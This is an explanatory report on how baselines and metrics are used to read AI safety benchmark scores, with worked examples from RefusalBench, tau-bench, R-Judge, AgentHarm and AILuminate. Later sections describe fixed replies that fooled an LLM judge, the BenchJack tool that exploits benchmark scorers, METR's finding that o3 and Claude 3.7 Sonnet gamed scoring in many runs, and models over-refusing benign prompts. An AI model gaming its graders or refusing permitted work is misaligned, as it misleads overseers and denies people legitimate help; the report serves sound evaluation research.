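# Reference baselines for reading AI evaluation scores and small gains on safety benchmarks

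## What is a reference baseline, and why does a score need one?

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models for safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. The resulting score, usually a percentage, is hard to interpret on its own. A reference baseline is a second score to compare it with, obtained on the same test by a named system, rule or group of people.

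Suppose a model scores 60% on a safety test of 100 questions. If every question has four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, 35 points below the model. If the questions are yes-or-no, guessing scores 50% on average and the gap shrinks to 10 points. Now suppose the test asks whether each of 100 requests is dangerous, and 58 are. A program that always answers "dangerous" scores 58% without reading any of them, and the model beats it by two questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, notes in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without a baseline, nobody can say whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

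In this report, an item is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark. A metric is the formula that turns results on the items into a score. Before the metric is applied, a judge classifies each response as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe. The judge may be a fixed rule but is often a second language model.

To interpret a claim such as "the model gained two points", a reader also needs to know whether higher or lower scores are better. Higher is better on a test of knowledge, but many safety benchmarks report a violation rate, the share of a model's responses that break the benchmark's safety standard. A lower violation rate is safer, so a move from 6% to 4% is an improvement.

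### Four kinds of baseline

The floor baseline is the score of a system that does not do the task, such as one that guesses, always gives the same answer, or takes no action. A score no higher than this is no evidence of the ability being tested. In *CHD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which models diagnose congenital heart defects from scans, a rule that ignores the scan scores 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the AI models scored between 0.18 and 0.23, and without the baseline a reader would take 0.23 as a sign of weak diagnostic skill.

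A reference model, by contrast, shows whether a system does better or worse than a known one. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons that measures how often chatbots give dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable responses. Most of its grades are based on the relative ratio, which is the tested system's violation rate divided by the reference's. For example, if a chatbot violated the standard on 2% of prompts and the reference did so on 4%, the ratio would be 0.5. The benchmark's reference is a composite of two small models with relatively open weights. The ratio shows how a chatbot compares with its peers, but not whether any of them is safe enough for a given use.

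A human baseline compares the model with people who took the same test. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that members of the public score 45% on the 100-question test and safety specialists score 85%. The model's 60% is above the first group's score and far below the second's, so whether the model is "better than humans" depends on who took the test. A usable human baseline therefore includes a description of the people and the conditions they worked under. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who report tests of chemical and biological capabilities to provide this description.

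The no-AI control measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. Researchers give one group of people a task with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and give another group the same tools plus the model. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. If 40 of 100 volunteers finish the task with the search engine and 46 of 100 finish it with the model as well (invented figures again), the uplift is six percentage points. This differs from a human baseline, in which people take the test in the model's place. A model can score well by itself and still add almost nothing for someone who has a search engine. It can also score modestly but help a great deal with the one step where people get stuck.

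### The measures, on 100 items

Much safety testing is classification. A filter labels requests as harmful or harmless, and a judge labels responses as unsafe or safe. The table below compares an imaginary detector with two constant policies, which give the same answer to every item. Of the 100 items, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe.

| | Detector | Always "safe" | Always "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
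| Unsafe items flagged (true positives) | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Unsafe items missed (false negatives) | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Safe items flagged (false positives) | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Safe items passed (true negatives) | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| **Accuracy**: share of all items sorted correctly | 85% | 80% | 20% |
| **Recall**: share of unsafe items flagged | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| **Specificity**: share of safe items passed | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
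| **Precision**: share of flagged items that are unsafe | 60% | undefined | 20% |
| **F1**: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| **Balanced accuracy**: average of recall and specificity | 81.3% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread, because it depends on the mix of items. The detector's 85% is only five points above the accuracy of a rule that labels every item safe, and that rule would reach 99% if only one of the hundred items were unsafe. By contrast, a policy that gives every item the same label always scores exactly 50% on balanced accuracy, whatever the mix.

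Precision also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items. If 2% of items are unsafe and the same detector's recall and specificity are unchanged, its precision falls from 60% to about 11%, because most of what it flags now comes from the large pool of safe items. F1 also changes with the mix because it is calculated from precision and recall. It ignores true negatives, since its formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

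With more than two classes, evaluators often compute F1 for each class and take the unweighted average, which is called macro F1. The heart-scan scores above are macro F1 scores. Micro F1 pools the counts from all classes and computes one F1 from the totals. When every item has exactly one label and gets exactly one answer, micro F1 equals accuracy.

Recall and specificity also matter when the detector judges other models, because together they determine how much of a real difference between those models appears in the measured scores. A judge with the detector's figures flags 75% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 12.5% of safe ones. If 20% of one model's responses and 16% of another's are truly unsafe, the judge flags 25% and 22.5% of their responses respectively, so a true gap of 4 points is measured as 2.5 points.

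Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the general rule. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by J, where

J = recall + specificity − 1,

a quantity known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.625. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so choosing the judge with the best balanced accuracy also means choosing the one that shrinks differences least. In one of their examples, on 1,000 labelled responses of which about 8% were violations, accuracy favoured one judge by 0.90 to 0.85 while balanced accuracy favoured the other by 0.81 to 0.75. The second judge caught 76% of violations, against 57% for the first. The rule holds only if the judge makes its mistakes at the same rates on every model, and Collot and colleagues concede that language-model judges can favour responses from their own model family.

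### Standard error and confidence interval

Any score comes from a limited sample. If the test had used a different 100 questions of the same sort, or if the model had answered the same questions a second time, the 60% might have been 56% or 63%. The standard error is the typical size of such differences.

*ViSTA* (2026), a study of how well language models read patients' records over time, includes several floor baselines. One uses no information about the patient and always gives the letter that was most often correct in the training questions. Since each question has four options, this baseline should score about 25%. Across eleven categories of 200 questions each, its scores ranged from 21% to 30.5%. The standard error for 200 such questions is about 3 points, so luck alone would produce roughly that spread.

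A confidence interval is a range around a score that allows for this kind of variation. If an evaluator computes 95% intervals properly over many evaluations, about 95 in 100 of them will contain the true value. For a score of 60% on 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, and the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. A guessing rate of 25% is far outside that interval, and 50% is at its edge. 58% is well inside, so 100 questions are too few to show that the model is better than the program that always answers "dangerous".

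"True value" can mean two things here. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most claims about safety concern generalized accuracy. Its intervals are wider because they must also account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ reliably on a benchmark's own questions while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

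Some baselines have a standard error of their own. The expected score from guessing among four options is exactly 25%, but an average from a dozen human volunteers is a rough estimate, so a comparison with it includes error from both the baseline and the model's score.

### Thermal comfort: a gain over the wrong baseline

Research on heating and cooling in buildings offers a recent example of what happens without a floor baseline. Engineers want to predict whether someone would prefer a room cooler, warmer or unchanged. Fitting a model to one person requires many survey answers from that person. In 2023 Quintana and colleagues proposed cohort models, which group people by personality or by similar preferences and predict a newcomer's answers from the group's data. They reported that the better versions improved on a general-purpose model trained on everybody.

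Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, repeated the work on one of the two original datasets, 20 people in Singapore over six months, and on a new one with 72 participants. Three of the five original authors joined them. On the Singapore data the median accuracies per person were as follows:

| Method | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model fitted to the individual | 0.74 |
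| Always the individual's own most common answer | 0.70 |
| Best cohort model | 0.69 |
| Always the most common answer in the pooled data | 0.64 |
| Best cohort model built from background surveys alone | 0.58 |
| General-purpose model | 0.52 |

The original study's baseline was a general-purpose model, which did worse than a rule that gives the same answer whatever the temperature, humidity or other conditions in the room. The best cohort model's lead over that baseline, 0.69 to 0.52, looks large, but its lead over the constant answer is smaller.

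How badly the cohort models fare depends on which constant answer one picks. Hirsch and colleagues write in their discussion that majority-class prediction outperformed every cohort model on this dataset, but in their abstract that it performed on par. The medians fit the abstract's wording better. The rule based on the individual's own past answers beats the best cohort model by 0.01, but cohort models are meant largely to do without those answers. The pooled rule, which doesn't use them, falls 0.05 short of the best cohort model.

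The cohort models look worse on macro F1, scoring about 0.3 on both datasets, below the 0.33 that random guessing gets when three classes are equally common. Most answers in the data were "no change", so a model can get high accuracy by predicting little else. For one participant, 225 of 231 answers were "no change", and the model fitted to that person was 97% accurate but got none of the other six right. Macro F1 usually counts a class missing from someone's test answers as a zero, so the 0.3 probably overstates the failure somewhat.

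Besides missing baselines, Hirsch and colleagues found too few answers per person, settings tuned on the test data, and a row number among the model's inputs that revealed the time of year. A constant-answer baseline would not have fixed these other faults, but it takes only a few lines of code and would have shown before publication that something was wrong.

Other fields have made the same omission. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, list cases from cell biology, time-series forecasting and recommendation systems in which simple methods matched or beat elaborate ones. They then had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each of 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each introduced a new deep-learning method. On 12 of the 36, the typical attempt matched or beat the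 published score. The paper uses "simple" loosely, since its rules excluded pretrained models and capped running time at 30 minutes but allowed small neural networks. For most tasks, the AI model could also read the score it had to match.

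## How well can a system score without doing the task?

The original thermal-comfort study lacked a floor baseline, the score a system can get without doing the task. On safety benchmarks, this floor can be surprisingly high. A program can guess, give one fixed answer, take no action or refuse every request. With more work, someone can write a reply or a program designed only to score high.

### Guessing

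When every question has m options, a random guesser's expected score is p = 1/m. With four options that is 25%, even if A is the right answer more often than D. The guesser's actual score varies around this figure with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. With four options, that is 4.3 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.4 points on 1,000.

This spread matters because developers often run a test many times and report the best result. They may try different wordings of the instructions, or different worked examples to show the model before each question, a method known as in-context learning. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should compete with the best of t random guessers, not with the average guesser. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers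 right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, so the expected score of the best one is

(1/n) × Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 1 to n.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly k answers right. For four-option questions the formula gives these expected best scores:

| Number of guessers | Test of 100 questions | Test of 1,000 questions |
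|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 32% | 27% |
| 200 | 37% | 29% |

Suppose a developer tries 200 prompts on the 100-question test and the best one scores 36%. The usual baseline is 25%, and a single guesser reaches 36% less than 1% of the time. But among 200 guessers, at least one reaches 36% about 85% of the time. With two options per question, ten guessers are enough to raise the expected best score on 100 questions from 50% to 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno calculate that it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same expected best score on 1,000 questions.

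Yauney and Mimno tested how often the choice of baseline changes a conclusion. They ran six small language models on 16 multiple-choice tasks, with at most 200 questions per task and usually 200 sets of worked examples, and compared 288 best scores with both the ordinary guessing rate and the best of the random guessers. Of the 255 scores that beat the ordinary guessing rate, 56 (22%) did not beat the best random guesser. Five tasks accounted for 51 of those 56 scores, and eight tasks had none. The models were also compressed to make the setting hard, so the 22% is weak evidence of how often stronger models would fail the same comparison. The stricter baseline matters when scores are close to chance and the test is small.

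The expected best score of 200 random guessers can also be too strict a baseline. If a model gives nearly the same answers whatever the prompt, its 200 scores vary less than those of 200 independent guessers, so luck raises its best score less. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and then running it once on a fresh set. The right baseline for that second score is the ordinary 25% expected by chance.

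### Always answering "unsafe"

A fixed answer can score much better than guessing on some metrics. In the R-Judge benchmark, the model under test reads 571 records of AI agents at work and decides whether each one is unsafe. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are labelled unsafe, and the headline metric is F1.

The F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe" follows directly from the share of unsafe items. Call that share π, and let N be the number of items. The program correctly flags all πN unsafe items and wrongly flags all (1 − π)N safe ones. It misses nothing, so there are no false negatives. Putting these counts into the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

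F1 = 2πN / (2πN + (1 − π)N) = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, the result is 0.690. The floor rises with the share of unsafe records. It would be 0.18 if 10% of the records were unsafe and 0.89 if 80% were.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025 with this constant policy on R-Judge. Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored below the policy, with F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree and the policy can't.

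For F1, always giving the positive label is the strongest strategy that ignores the content, so it is a better floor than a coin flip. A program that flags a random fraction q of the records has precision π and recall q, so its F1 is 2πq / (π + q). This rises with q and is highest when the program flags everything. On R-Judge, flagging half the records at random scores about 0.51, which is 0.18 less than flagging all of them.

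Two models in the study have nearly the same F1 despite behaving very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini discriminates well and cautiously. It correctly passed 97% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, behaves almost exactly like the constant policy. It passed only 4% of the safe records (a specificity of 0.04), and its balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies that it flagged nearly every unsafe one. From those figures, its F1 works out at about 0.70.

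Balanced accuracy separates o3-mini, which scores 0.76, from Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.52, and the constant policy scores 0.5. Scores can also be chance-corrected by setting the floor to zero, but doing this to F1 would not have separated the two models. Specificity alone has the opposite weakness to F1, because a program that always answers "safe" gets a perfect 1. An evaluator therefore has to find the constant policy that scores highest on the metric in use.

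Wang and colleagues note that statisticians already knew of this property of F1. They ran each model only once per benchmark, but the constant policy's score of 0.690 is calculated exactly and doesn't depend on those runs. The result also shows that a model can score below a floor baseline and still have some ability at the task. The five models below 0.690 did poorly on F1 because they flagged too few records, and a second metric was needed to see what they could do.

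### Refusing every request

Many safety benchmarks consist entirely of requests that a model should refuse. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" gets a perfect violation rate of 0% on such a test, even though it would be useless as a product. To detect this problem, evaluators have to include harmless requests and measure how often the model refuses them, which is called over-refusal.

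Youden's J combines the two results. The previous section defined it as recall plus specificity minus 1. If a refusal counts as flagging a request as dangerous, this becomes

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

If the score is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses, a program that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that answers everything gets 0 − 0 = 0. Refusing at random also scores 0 on average, because it refuses both kinds of request equally often. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones gets a negative score.

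Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) applied J to biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design, keeping the task the same within each set but changing the target protein. The benign version concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag, and the borderline version concerns a protein from a more dangerous organism. The dual-use version, named for knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, concerns a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026, they gave each of the 141 prompts to each of 19 models five times.

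They also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-behaved model should refuse. In the last column below, these prompts replace the dual-use ones as the dangerous set.

| System | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | J | J with openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
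| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Program that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts, more than any other model, so it would look the safest on a simple count of refusals. But its J of 0.038 is barely above the J of a program that refuses everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate, at 46.3%, but had the highest J because it refused so few benign prompts.

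The Claude Opus results show how a change between versions can look like progress on a test that uses only harmful prompts. Between versions 4.5 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, and nearly all the new refusals were on benign prompts, so J dropped from 0.671 to 0.234. The project's online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, later listed Opus 4.8 with 57% benign refusals and a J of 0.43. Two of the three AI judges had changed by then, so part of that recovery could come from the change in judges.

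Models with opposite practical problems can have similar values of J. Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same value, although one refused nearly everything and the other almost nothing. A reader needs both refusal rates to see this difference.

J also depends on which requests the evaluator calls dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview looks poor when the dangerous set consists of dual-use prompts (J = 0.132) and excellent when it consists of openly harmful ones (J = 0.922). The dual-use prompts are framed as legitimate research, and a developer might reasonably want its model to answer some of them, so a low J on those prompts could reflect that policy as easily as a failure to notice the risk. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is the harder test. The online leaderboard uses the openly harmful version, so its figures do not match the paper's main ones.

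The refusal rate also depends on how the judges classify responses. Gemini gave partial help with caveats on 64.3% of the dual-use trials, and none of these responses count as refusals. The paper also defines its main measure, the refusal rate, inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and empty or off-topic replies, but the published rates count direct refusals and evasive replies. Under the methods section's definition, Gemini's dual-use refusal rate would be 9.0% instead of 17.0%.

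### Doing nothing

The simplest baseline for an agent is one that takes no actions. On τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service representative for a simulated airline or shop. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them where the company's rules allow. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35%.

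The do-nothing agent passes some tasks because they are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is that the booking stays as it was. The database is unchanged whether an agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and declines, or does nothing at all.

The GPT-4o agent may still have had some skill. Out of every 100 airline tasks, 38 need no action and 62 do. An agent that passes 35 could have passed only no-action tasks, or it could have completed 35 of the 62 harder ones while wrongly changing something in every no-action task. Separate pass rates for the two groups would distinguish these cases, and the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes are the ones that need no action.

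An empty run passes a much smaller share of τ-bench's retail tasks than of its airline tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that it passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Those five require no change to the database and no specific information in the reply. Because the floors differ so much, the airline figure shouldn't be applied to τ-bench as a whole.

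Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the scoring program was at fault. When they altered one database entry in a run that had passed, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer had the same effect. The scorer was therefore working as intended, and the tasks themselves were the reason a system could pass without doing them. Better scoring of the final result can't fix this when doing nothing gives the right result.

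The same team found a higher floor on ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them helped build. An agent must download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 out of 100. A short script of fixed rules, with no language model, averaged 96.8.

Two faults together produced this near-tie. The software around the model handled the repeated requests, the duplicates and the final submission, which left the model little to decide. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the accompanying paperwork but didn't compare the records with the true ones. A submission with no records but tidy paperwork scored about 65%, and a set of invented records scored 98.7%, the same as the correct set.

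When Zhang and colleagues made the models do these steps themselves and compared their records with the true ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974. The two lowest scored 0 because they never submitted usable records, which is partly a limitation of the new set-up. Even so, a single number from the script had already shown that a score of 97.5 was almost no evidence about the model.

### Looking safe through inability

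High scores for do-nothing agents are almost built into tests of harmful work, whereas on tests of useful work they are an oddity that designers can try to remove. AgentHarm gives an agent tools and asks it to carry out harmful tasks in several steps. Each task has a list of criteria, and the scorer computes the fraction that the agent met. Wang and colleagues, who included AgentHarm in the same study as R-Judge, subtract the average fraction from 1 to get a safety score, so higher is safer. The benchmark also records whether the agent refused, but the score does not include that record.

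An agent that stops at once would meet few or none of the criteria and get a safety score close to a perfect 1. Incompetence also raises the score. Suppose one agent refuses 89 out of 100 harmful tasks and completes the other 11 in full. A second agent accepts all 100 but keeps calling the wrong tools and forgetting steps, so it meets 11% of the criteria on average. Both get a safety score of 0.89, even though the second agent attempted every harmful task.

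Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models in the study, had the highest safety score, 0.89. Mistral-Large and Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest, 0.24. If the AgentHarm score measured caution, Llama-3.1-8B would be the most cautious of the 18.

The model's other results make that hard to believe. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, the model scored 0.32 for resistance, while 13 of the 18 models scored above 0.7. On R-Judge, it labeled almost everything unsafe. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, it got 30.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

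Inability may explain Llama-3.1-8B's safety score, but these figures don't prove it. Mistral-Nemo had an even lower GPQA score, 28.0%, and its AgentHarm safety score was only 0.35, so a model can be weak at science questions and still complete harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B may have refused many tasks, failed many, or both, and we can't tell which from the safety score.

Evaluators can distinguish refusal from inability by publishing the refusal rate next to the score and by giving the agent harmless tasks that need the same tools and a similar number of steps. A model that completes the harmless tasks but not the harmful ones is capable of the work and is declining to do harm. If it fails at both, it lacks the ability, and its safety may disappear once someone gives it better tools or replaces it with a more capable version. AgentDojo, another benchmark in the study, includes a similar check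 by scoring both whether the agent resisted an attack and whether it finished the user's task, so an agent that does nothing scores well on security but poorly on usefulness.

A model's inability to do the task can also affect its score through missing data. On InjecAgent, the share of output that the scorer could read ranged from 100% down to 38.7% across models, and the main resistance score leaves out the rest. Wang and colleagues also calculated each model's score with every unreadable output counted as safe, then with every one counted as a successful attack. For the model with the least readable output, these two scores are 61 points apart. A comparison that leaves out the unreadable cases relies on the untested assumption that the model would have behaved in them much as it did in the rest.

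### Fixed replies that fool a judge

When a language model acts as judge, someone can write a fixed reply that targets the judge instead of the task. In the best-known demonstration, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question, and entered them in AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark tests general helpfulness with 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model (a version of GPT-4 at the time) compares the system's reply with one from a reference model and picks the better.

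The team tried simple replies containing self-praise or instructions for the judge to choose them, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. Simple attempts therefore scored close to zero on this benchmark, as a program that ignores the question should.

The team then wrote a reply to confuse the judge, and it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%. An automated search for a better version raised this to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. On two similar benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, optimised replies scored 83.0 out of 100 and 9.55 out of 10, compared with 82.6 and 8.96 for the best verified real models. The search used other public instructions, so the reply worked without knowledge of the test questions.

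Achieving the 86.5% took deliberate effort against one judge, which newer models have since overtaken. The figure measures how high an attacker could push that judge's score in 2024, so it doesn't belong in a table beside guessing or refusing, though it is often quoted as if any constant reply could earn it. An honest model's score should be compared with the naive score, which is below 1%.

A system that politely refuses every prompt scores well on a safety benchmark that contains only harmful prompts, because the judge correctly rates each refusal as safe, whereas a fixed reply has to trick the judge to score well on a helpfulness benchmark such as AlpacaEval.

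### Attacks on agent benchmarks

In 2026 a group at the University of California, Berkeley applied the same adversarial approach to benchmarks for agents. It built a program to score as high as possible without solving any tasks, and ran it on eight widely used benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports the results from April. The program scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer.

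A longer paper from May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes BenchJack, a tool that has AI coding agents search a benchmark for weaknesses and then tests whether a program can exploit them. Run on ten benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and command-line work, BenchJack obtained near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving a task, and identified 219 separate flaws.

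These scores are upper limits on what cheating could achieve, so subtracting them from a model's result, as one might subtract a guessing rate, would be a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues gave GAIA's scoring program five plausible but invented answers, all five failed. An agent that makes up answers gets nothing on GAIA, while a program designed to attack the benchmark gets about 98%. The gap was similar on AlpacaEval, where a naive constant reply scored less than 1% and an optimised one scored 86.5%.

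An adversarial ceiling matters for a particular score only if the model tried to game the scoring. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley cite the evaluation group METR, which found two models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing this in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Neither of the Berkeley audits measured how often this happens on the benchmarks they attacked, so they don't show that any published result is false. But given the flaws they found, a near-perfect score on an unrepaired benchmark needs support from records of what the agent did.

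Some benchmarks seem repairable. The Berkeley team had BenchJack alternate between attacking and patching four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The share of tasks it could pass by cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of them, OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, the share fell to zero within three rounds. These figures count only the attacks that BenchJack could find, and a more capable agent may find others.

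## How does grading against a reference model work?

To help buyers judge which of two working chatbots is safer, evaluators compare each one with a known model. A floor baseline can show that a score is meaningless, but it can't show which chatbot is safer. In AILuminate, MLCommons picks the reference model by a fixed rule and turns the comparison into one of five grades. Developers also compare each new model with their own previous one, usually on tests they run themselves.

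### From prompts to a grade

AILuminate version 1.0 tests chatbots in English, with one prompt and one reply per test. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, count as hazards only in some settings.

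The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. MLCommons keeps them private so that developers can't train on them, and offers a separate practice set of the same size. Ghosh and colleagues explain that some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, while others imitate one who tries a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the chatbot's replies.

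Several language models then judge each reply, and a rule combines their labels into one verdict. Some of these judges are open models that MLCommons tuned on human-labelled replies, using the majority label from three raters per reply. Others are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. MLCommons does not disclose the exact models or the combining rule, because a developer could use them to filter a chatbot's replies and earn a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

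The judges apply a written standard, and some violations are much milder than others. A reply that gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer violates the standard even if the advice is sound, and the overall score counts that violation as much as help with a nerve agent.

The grade depends on the system's violation rate and on the relative ratio, which compares that rate with the reference's. The table gives the grade boundaries, and its last column converts them into counts for a hypothetical reference with 72 violations in 12,000 replies (0.6%).

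| Grade | Condition | Violations, if the reference has 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13 to 36 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 37 to 107 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 108 to 215 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 216 or more |

Against this reference, a model with 38 violations has a ratio of 0.53 and is graded Good, while one with 35 has a ratio of 0.49 and is graded Very Good. The two models differ by three replies in 12,000. A model with 107 violations is also graded Good, although it has nearly three times as many as the model with 38. The grade also depends on the reference's own count. If the reference had 76 violations instead of 72, the model with 38 would have a ratio of exactly 0.5 and be graded Very Good without any change in its behaviour.

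Ghosh and colleagues want the single overall grade to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system. A buyer who requires a grade of Very Good would accept the model with 35 violations and reject the one with 38.

Only the Excellent grade depends on an absolute level of violations. A program that refuses every request would earn it, because the benchmark has no harmless prompts. MLCommons concedes in its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that a harmless but useless system is possible, and calls it an outlier.

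### How MLCommons builds the reference

MLCommons bases the reference on systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights, which let outsiders download and run the model. It takes the two such systems that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their two scores. If their violation rates are 8% and 14%, the reference rate is 14%.

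This rule guarantees that at least two small, widely available systems earn Good or better, because one has a ratio of exactly 1 and the other a ratio of 1 or less. It also makes the scale more lenient. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades Gemma 2 9b, a small open-weight model from Google, Very Good in its English results, so Gemma's violation rate is at most half the reference rate. If MLCommons had used the better of the two scores, every system's ratio would at least double, and a system that now ties with the reference would drop from Good to Fair or lower.

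MLCommons also applies the rule to each hazard separately, so different hazards may have references from different models. Suppose one small model violates the standard on 10% of hate prompts and 20% of privacy prompts, and a second does the reverse. On a test with only these two hazards, the reference rate is 20% for each hazard but 15% overall. A chatbot that violates the standard on 10% of each kind of prompt has a ratio of 0.5 on each hazard, which is graded Very Good, but 0.67 overall, which is graded Good.

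Actual reference rates can be far above the 0.6% in the invented example. MLCommons' results page *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* lists grade boundaries of 15.1%, 45.2% and 90.3% for indiscriminate weapons. Dividing them by 0.5, 1.5 and 3 gives a reference rate of about 30%. A chatbot could therefore break the standard on 45% of the weapons prompts and still be graded Good. The other hazards have lower implied reference rates, down to about 10% for hate. The judges' false alarms inflate all these figures by an unknown amount.

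Oddly, MLCommons gives Good two meanings in the same list of answers: a "competitive level of safety" for a chatbot given the state of the art, and the "minimum acceptable level". The ratio can support the first meaning because it compares a chatbot with other systems. But a minimum acceptable level depends on how much harm a given use can tolerate, which the ratio doesn't measure. For example, two small models always earn at least Good by construction, however often they break the standard.

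### Does judge error cancel out?

Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, random variation in a chatbot's replies, and mistakes by the judges. They consider the judges' mistakes the largest source they have observed. They designed the ensemble to miss few violations, which means it wrongly flags many acceptable replies. The upper and lower bounds they calculate for a system's score from these two error rates can span more than one grade, and the range widens as the score gets worse.

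MLCommons says in its FAQ that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. More prompts average out random mistakes, but they don't correct a judge's consistent bias. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies will do so whether the test has 1,000 prompts or a million.

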